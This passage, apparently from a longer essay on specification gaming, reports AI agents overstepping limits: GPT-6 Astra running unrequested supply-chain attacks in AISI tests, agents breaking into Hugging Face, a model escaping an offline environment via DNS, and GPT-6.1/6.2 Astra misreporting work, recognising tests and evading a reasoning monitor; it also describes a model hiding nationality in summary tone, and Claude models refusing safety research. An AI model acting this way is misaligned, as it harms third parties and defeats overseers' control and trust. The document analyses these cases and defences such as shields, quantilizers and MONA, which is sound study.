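The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The question was whether Astra would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The exercise took place entirely in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, against targets outside the exercise:

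| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The table shows that a model can carry out a strategy that a model released only a little earlier could not. It doesn't show that newer models are more inclined to break the rules, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and GPT-5.5's score of zero may partly reflect a lack of skill.

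AISI had also seen unrequested attacks outside a simulation. In a routine test it reported in August 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in 10 of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

These systems are also useful because they can find unexpected routes. For another exercise, AISI built a well-protected practice network without planting any way in, and gave the models only a goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and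 cost $168.

In that exercise, people had asked the models to break in, so the models' inventiveness served the intended goal. But people who build a test can overlook a weakness in it as easily as people who write a reward can, and here a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had planned.

### Faulty tests and leading prompts

Many of these results come from flawed tests, so critics can reasonably ask whether the tests caused the behaviour. When a task is impossible, no honest strategy can score well. In the delivery example, this would be like removing the first two rows of the table and then criticising the choice between the other two. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove the agents towards cheating. The share of agents that cheated in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how often they would cheat at ordinary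 work.

But ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, such as delivering a parcel to an address that doesn't exist, and people expect the driver to report the problem. The agents could likewise have answered honestly that they found no way in, and the faulty test didn't require them to attack another company.

METR says that its general prompts and the exact instructions for each task can also affect how often a model cheats. In AISI's August test, the instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. OpenAI objected that the instructions didn't explain how the agents could use their live internet connection. Wording may have affected the chess study too, because a model told simply to win might treat any method as allowed.

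To some extent, this objection only restates the problem. Specification gaming happens because people leave things out of their instructions, and nobody can list every forbidden method in advance. The objection still matters in practice, because specification gaming would be easy to fix if clearer wording removed it. The evidence suggests that clearer wording helps but isn't enough. When AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The agents in the Hugging Face case also had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that other approaches would fail.

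Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might have understood the reply the same way, so part of the 29.2% may come from a badly designed reply.

### Tests without the usual safeguards

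AISI and OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which are separate programs that block hacking activity. Testers do this to find out what a model can do. Customers normally use the models with these classifiers on, and AISI says OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the kind of attack it saw from Astra. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's August incident "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had internet access and no classifiers. He was more surprised that AISI hadn't isolated them from the internet.

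This is a strong reason not to read 29.2% as a forecast of what Astra will do for its customers. But a classifier blocks certain actions without changing which strategy the model would choose without it, and it works only where its designers know what to look for. A cyber classifier would not detect a delivery system that marks undelivered parcels as delivered, or an agent that changes a test so that its own program passes.

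AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. If the model noticed signs that the environment was simulated, it might have attacked more freely because nothing was at stake, or less freely because it suspected a test. The Hugging Face agents attacked a real company, which makes it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as behavior that occurs only in simulations.

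### Whether better models understand what people want

The most hopeful objection is that specification gaming happens when systems lack information about what their designers meant. The evolutionary program had no information about oscillators beyond a score. A modern language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want and can usually explain why an instruction was given. Better models might therefore game their objectives less, even though they have more strategies available.

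There is some evidence that it does. Socket, a software-security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, or about one task in 1,600, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

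A separate AISI report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research, but they did so openly, which is very different from sabotage. Those models are older than Astra.

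In AISI's tests for unrequested attacks, Astra behaved far worse than Sol, the reverse of OpenAI's finding. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered a wide range of tasks, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to create situations where such behaviour was likely. A model could behave better on most tasks and still be more dangerous in a few situations, particularly if it has become more skilled at carrying out an attack.

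The transcripts also give a reason to doubt that the systems lacked understanding. The Hugging Face agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Astra asked for permission before doing something it apparently knew it might not be allowed to do. Both seem to have understood roughly what people wanted. A system can know the intended objective and still act on the stated one if its training rewarded that, so greater understanding helps only if training also rewards acting on it.

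A fall in detected cheating does not prove that a model has stopped cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't show whether such a model behaves better or only hides its faults, because telling the difference requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

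## Can limits be set without losing the advantage?

A limit removes some of the strategies a system can use. If the delivery company locks its records so that the system can't edit them, it prevents the worst strategy without losing any of the advantage, because the system can still use its best one. If the company instead allows only the nearest-address rule, it also loses the gain from planning around traffic. It is hard to remove the harmful strategies and keep the useful ones when nobody knows in advance what the system will find.

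### Systems that only give advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI could work out what to do and leave people to do it. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about powerful AI agents, for neglecting the difference between an agent and a tool. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could.

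*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that would score well.

A tool can arrive at the same terrible plan as an agent because both do the same calculation. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that is asked how to prevent human suffering and proposes two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. Any user would reject the first, but the user's judgement protects people only when the summary shows the harm. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could also correctly recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, because a good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the most capable of those may be the AI itself.

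Approval also takes time. A dispatcher can check a route before the van leaves, but the Delft racing drone sets its motor speeds 500 times a second, too fast for a pilot to approve each setting.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful than tools, because a firm that waits for a person at every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because deciding what to compute next, which data to learn from and which experiment to run are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will also reason and learn better. The Sokoban network that walked in circles to gain thinking time is a small example of this, and GPT-6 Astra's route-finding programs in ARC-AGI-3 are a larger one.

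Gwern's argument is about what a system could do with its freedom, so it is open to the same reply as the containment argument. Kumar and colleagues' agents had more freedom than the workflows and still did worse on most tasks. Gwern's argument looks stronger for newer models, which make better use of their freedom.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) expects very capable AI to resemble a large collection of services, rather than the single mind pursuing a goal that much of this debate assumes. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources, and some develop new services. A service that designs circuits can be far better at it than any engineer without having any freedom outside circuit design. Many of the winning systems in earlier sections fit this description. AlphaZero could only choose moves, and AlphaEvolve could only propose programs for an evaluator to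 score.

A customer could still connect several services and leave them running, which would produce something much like an agent. Drexler doesn't deny this. In a later disclaimer, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of agent-focused concerns "is assumed, not debated".

### Two proposals from 2025

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face took a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over, from a model whose output doesn't affect the program's next step to one that writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that the benefits of the top level don't justify its risks. One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack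 and people caught the error by checking other systems. A year after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Taken literally, the ranking's top level already includes ordinary programming agents, because they write and run code. Most of those agents work in a restricted environment, and a person reviews the result. The ranking seems to ignore these limits, even though where code runs and what it can reach probably matter more than who wrote it.

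Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a different kind of system, called "Scientist AI," in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals in the world. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Researchers could use it to speed up science. Developers could also use it as a guard on an agent, by asking how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking those that are too likely to do so.

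Sceptics doubt that such a system would stay in its role. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carry out that action. Bengio and colleagues' proposal to use the system as a guard partly answers Gwern, because it would let companies keep their agents. But their paper is a research plan and doesn't measure how much useful work such a guard would block.

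### Checking the answer

When a correct answer is easy to recognise, people can let the system choose any method and check only the result. A validator checked the language models' plans, and exact arithmetic verified AlphaEvolve's matrix methods. Such a check removes only wrong answers, so the system keeps its whole advantage.

Few tasks can be checked so thoroughly. A program can confirm that a tour visits every address and add up its length, but it can't quickly confirm that no shorter tour exists. An owner who accepts only verified answers has to reject good answers that nobody knows how to verify.

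A slightly unreliable check can let through a large share of bad answers when good ones are rare. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 repairs to a program, of which 10 are good, and the tests pass every good repair and 1% of the bad ones. About 10 of the 990 bad repairs pass, so about half of the accepted repairs are bad. The share will be higher if the system has learned to look for repairs that pass the tests.

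Checking the answer also can't prevent harm while the system is searching for it. In the Hugging Face case, all the harm came from what the agents did during the search. Checking the answer is therefore a sufficient limit only for a system that can't affect anything else before it hands over its answer.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that stops a learning system from taking any action that could break a stated rule. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the method to reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace any unsafe action the learner chooses before it takes effect.

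A shield has to act early, because by the time an action would break the rule, every alternative may break it too. In an invented example, an electric van must never run out of charge away from its depot. It has 18 km of charge left and is 15 km from the depot. The next address is 5 km away and 14 km from the depot, so the van would arrive with 13 km of charge and couldn't get back. The shield has to refuse the trip while the van can still return to the depot.

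To work this out in advance, the shield's designers need a model of what each action can lead to. They then compute a set of safe states:

1. Start with every state that obeys the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every available action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

The shield permits an action only if all its possible results are in the final set. Every state in that set has at least one such action, so a van that starts safe stays safe as long as the model is right. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works, and it holds both during and after training.

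The rule lowers the best reachable score only if the best strategy breaks it. If the best strategy obeys the rule, the shield may even reduce the shortfall. Alshiekh and colleagues reported that shielded agents often learned faster, presumably because they didn't spend practice time on failures. However, if the model must cover the worst possible traffic, the shield will also block many trips that would have been fine.

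If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Even a small error can leave no permitted action, so Krinner and colleagues treated the walls of their racing drone's tunnel as soft constraints. The number of states also grows so quickly with the model's complexity that designers can compute an exact shield only for a fairly simple model.

Many rules can't be written in terms of states. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give the examples of an agent that manages a data centre within a fixed safe range and a computer-using agent that can't permanently delete a file. They consider such limits sensible but usable only in well-understood settings, where the dangerous actions are known and there are few ways to reach any particular result. An agent that can't delete a file could still overwrite it with blanks.

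OpenAI found a gap of this kind on 20 September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an internal research model training in a supposedly offline environment got around the restriction through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The network rule was reasonable, but OpenAI hadn't enforced it on every route the agent could try.

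### Limiting how hard a system optimises

Both limits so far need someone to describe what is forbidden. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed the quantilizer, which doesn't. It starts from a base behaviour, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as how often a human driver would choose each plan for the day. It ranks the actions by the stated score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total base probability, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it behaves like a driver having one of the best 1% of days, as the company measures them.

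Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and p(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions below the cut have p(a) = 0. Those above it have p(a) = γ(a)/q, because their base probabilities add up to q and have to be scaled up to add to 1. An action that straddles the cut falls in between. So for every action,

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which can be anything from zero upwards. Then

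expected harm = Σ p(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base behaviour

The proof doesn't depend on the value of h, so the bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, provided that the base behaviour rarely causes them.

Suppose that on one working day in 100,000, a human driver records every parcel as delivered and stays at the depot, which costs the company $10,000. The expected loss is 10 cents a day. An ordinary optimiser finds that this plan has the highest stated score and picks it every day, losing $10,000 each time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks it with probability 0.00001 ÷ 0.01, or one day in 1,000, so the expected loss is $10 a day, which is 100 times the loss from human drivers and the most the bound allows.

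The price is a lower score. If the stated scores of drivers' plans follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, the quantilizer's results are:

| q | Average stated score | Most that harm can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the drivers) | 80.0 | 1 time |
| 0.1 | 88.8 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 93.3 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 96.8 | 1,000 times |

Each further step multiplies the possible harm by ten and adds fewer points than the one before. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee. To keep the guarantee against every possible harm, a method cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was, because that action might be the harmful one. The quantilizer takes the highest-scoring actions and makes each of them exactly 1/q times as likely.

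The guarantee depends on how safe the base behaviour is. If human drivers caused a serious accident on 1% of days, a bound of 100 times that would permit one every day. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. A quantilizer that makes three choices in a row, each with q = 0.01, can make a harmful sequence up to a million (100³) times as likely as under the base behaviour. Choosing the whole day's plan in one draw keeps the factor at 100, but requires a realistic probability for every possible plan.

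A quantilizer makes unusual actions rare whether they are good or bad. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol about once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer based on human play, with q = 0.01, would have chosen it at most once in 100. In Go, this limit would therefore remove much of the freer system's advantage without preventing any harm, since the score measured exactly what the designers wanted.

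Language-model developers already use something similar when they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was for the original model, so keeping the best of 100 has the same bound as q = 0.01. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results on too much optimisation suggest that when the score is faulty, the limit can leave actual performance no worse or even improve it.

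### Rewarding steps that a person would approve

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put the limit into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. This is how a system learns to make an odd-looking move now for a benefit twenty moves later, and also how it learns to disable a sensor now and collect the reward later. Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), changes what each action earns:

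ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer gives approval before anyone sees the outcome, based on how useful the action is likely to be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer on its own. Tampering with a sensor earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

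One of the three tests used a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push in both. If the honest solution took 10 moves and the trick took 30 (invented figures), the honest agent would earn 0.90 and the cheating agent 1.70. The agent learned the trick under ordinary training. Under MONA, later rewards did not reinforce the moves that blocked the camera, and the agent pushed in only one box.

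In the second experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a poor program that passed them. Its measured score was higher than the MONA model's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

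The third test is the most interesting because it included a monitor. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and neither model triggered it. But the model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without information about nationality, because it had learned to convey that information through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but an otherwise identical English teacher, for whom the right decision in the data was rejection, as having very little disposable income. The MONA model reached about the best score possible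 without nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its decisions.

Approval has to be based on whether a step looks sensible beforehand. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model had made the loan decision, the hidden signal came back, because the summary could influence the copy. The judgement doesn't need to be very accurate, though. In the grid, noisy approval still produced good behaviour if the agent could also look a few steps ahead, but looking too far ahead brought back the trick with the camera.

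The tests favored MONA, because the researchers had designed all three to contain a trick that takes several steps. In the programming test, MONA lowered the measured score but improved the intended one. Where the measured score is accurate, MONA can only make results worse. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the experts who would have had to approve it thought it was a mistake. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose tricks people can usually still detect and correct.

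MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that fits in a single step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that only lists the expected outputs. Developers have to make the steps small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. The method doesn't rule out bad behaviour that comes from something other than training on these rewards. The two language-model tests had only two steps each and used a fairly weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they are limited evidence about agents that work for hours.

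### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had to make this trade-off with a commercial product when, on 28 September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

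The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes progress on "model laziness", where a model stops before the task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. That difficulty plausibly explains why the two changes came together. A missing password and a refused permission are both obstacles, and training that rewards a model for getting past the first may teach it to get past the second.

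More capable models don't always overstep their limits more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. The British institute AISI found in its own tests that Astra overstepped more often than Sol, so OpenAI's result applies only to the kind of situation it tested.

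Holding back GPT-6.1 caused OpenAI only a short delay. The company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as its most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

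It is less clear how much the delay improved safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger TheZvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may stay within its limits only during the test, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of safety for GPT-6.2 than they were for GPT-6.
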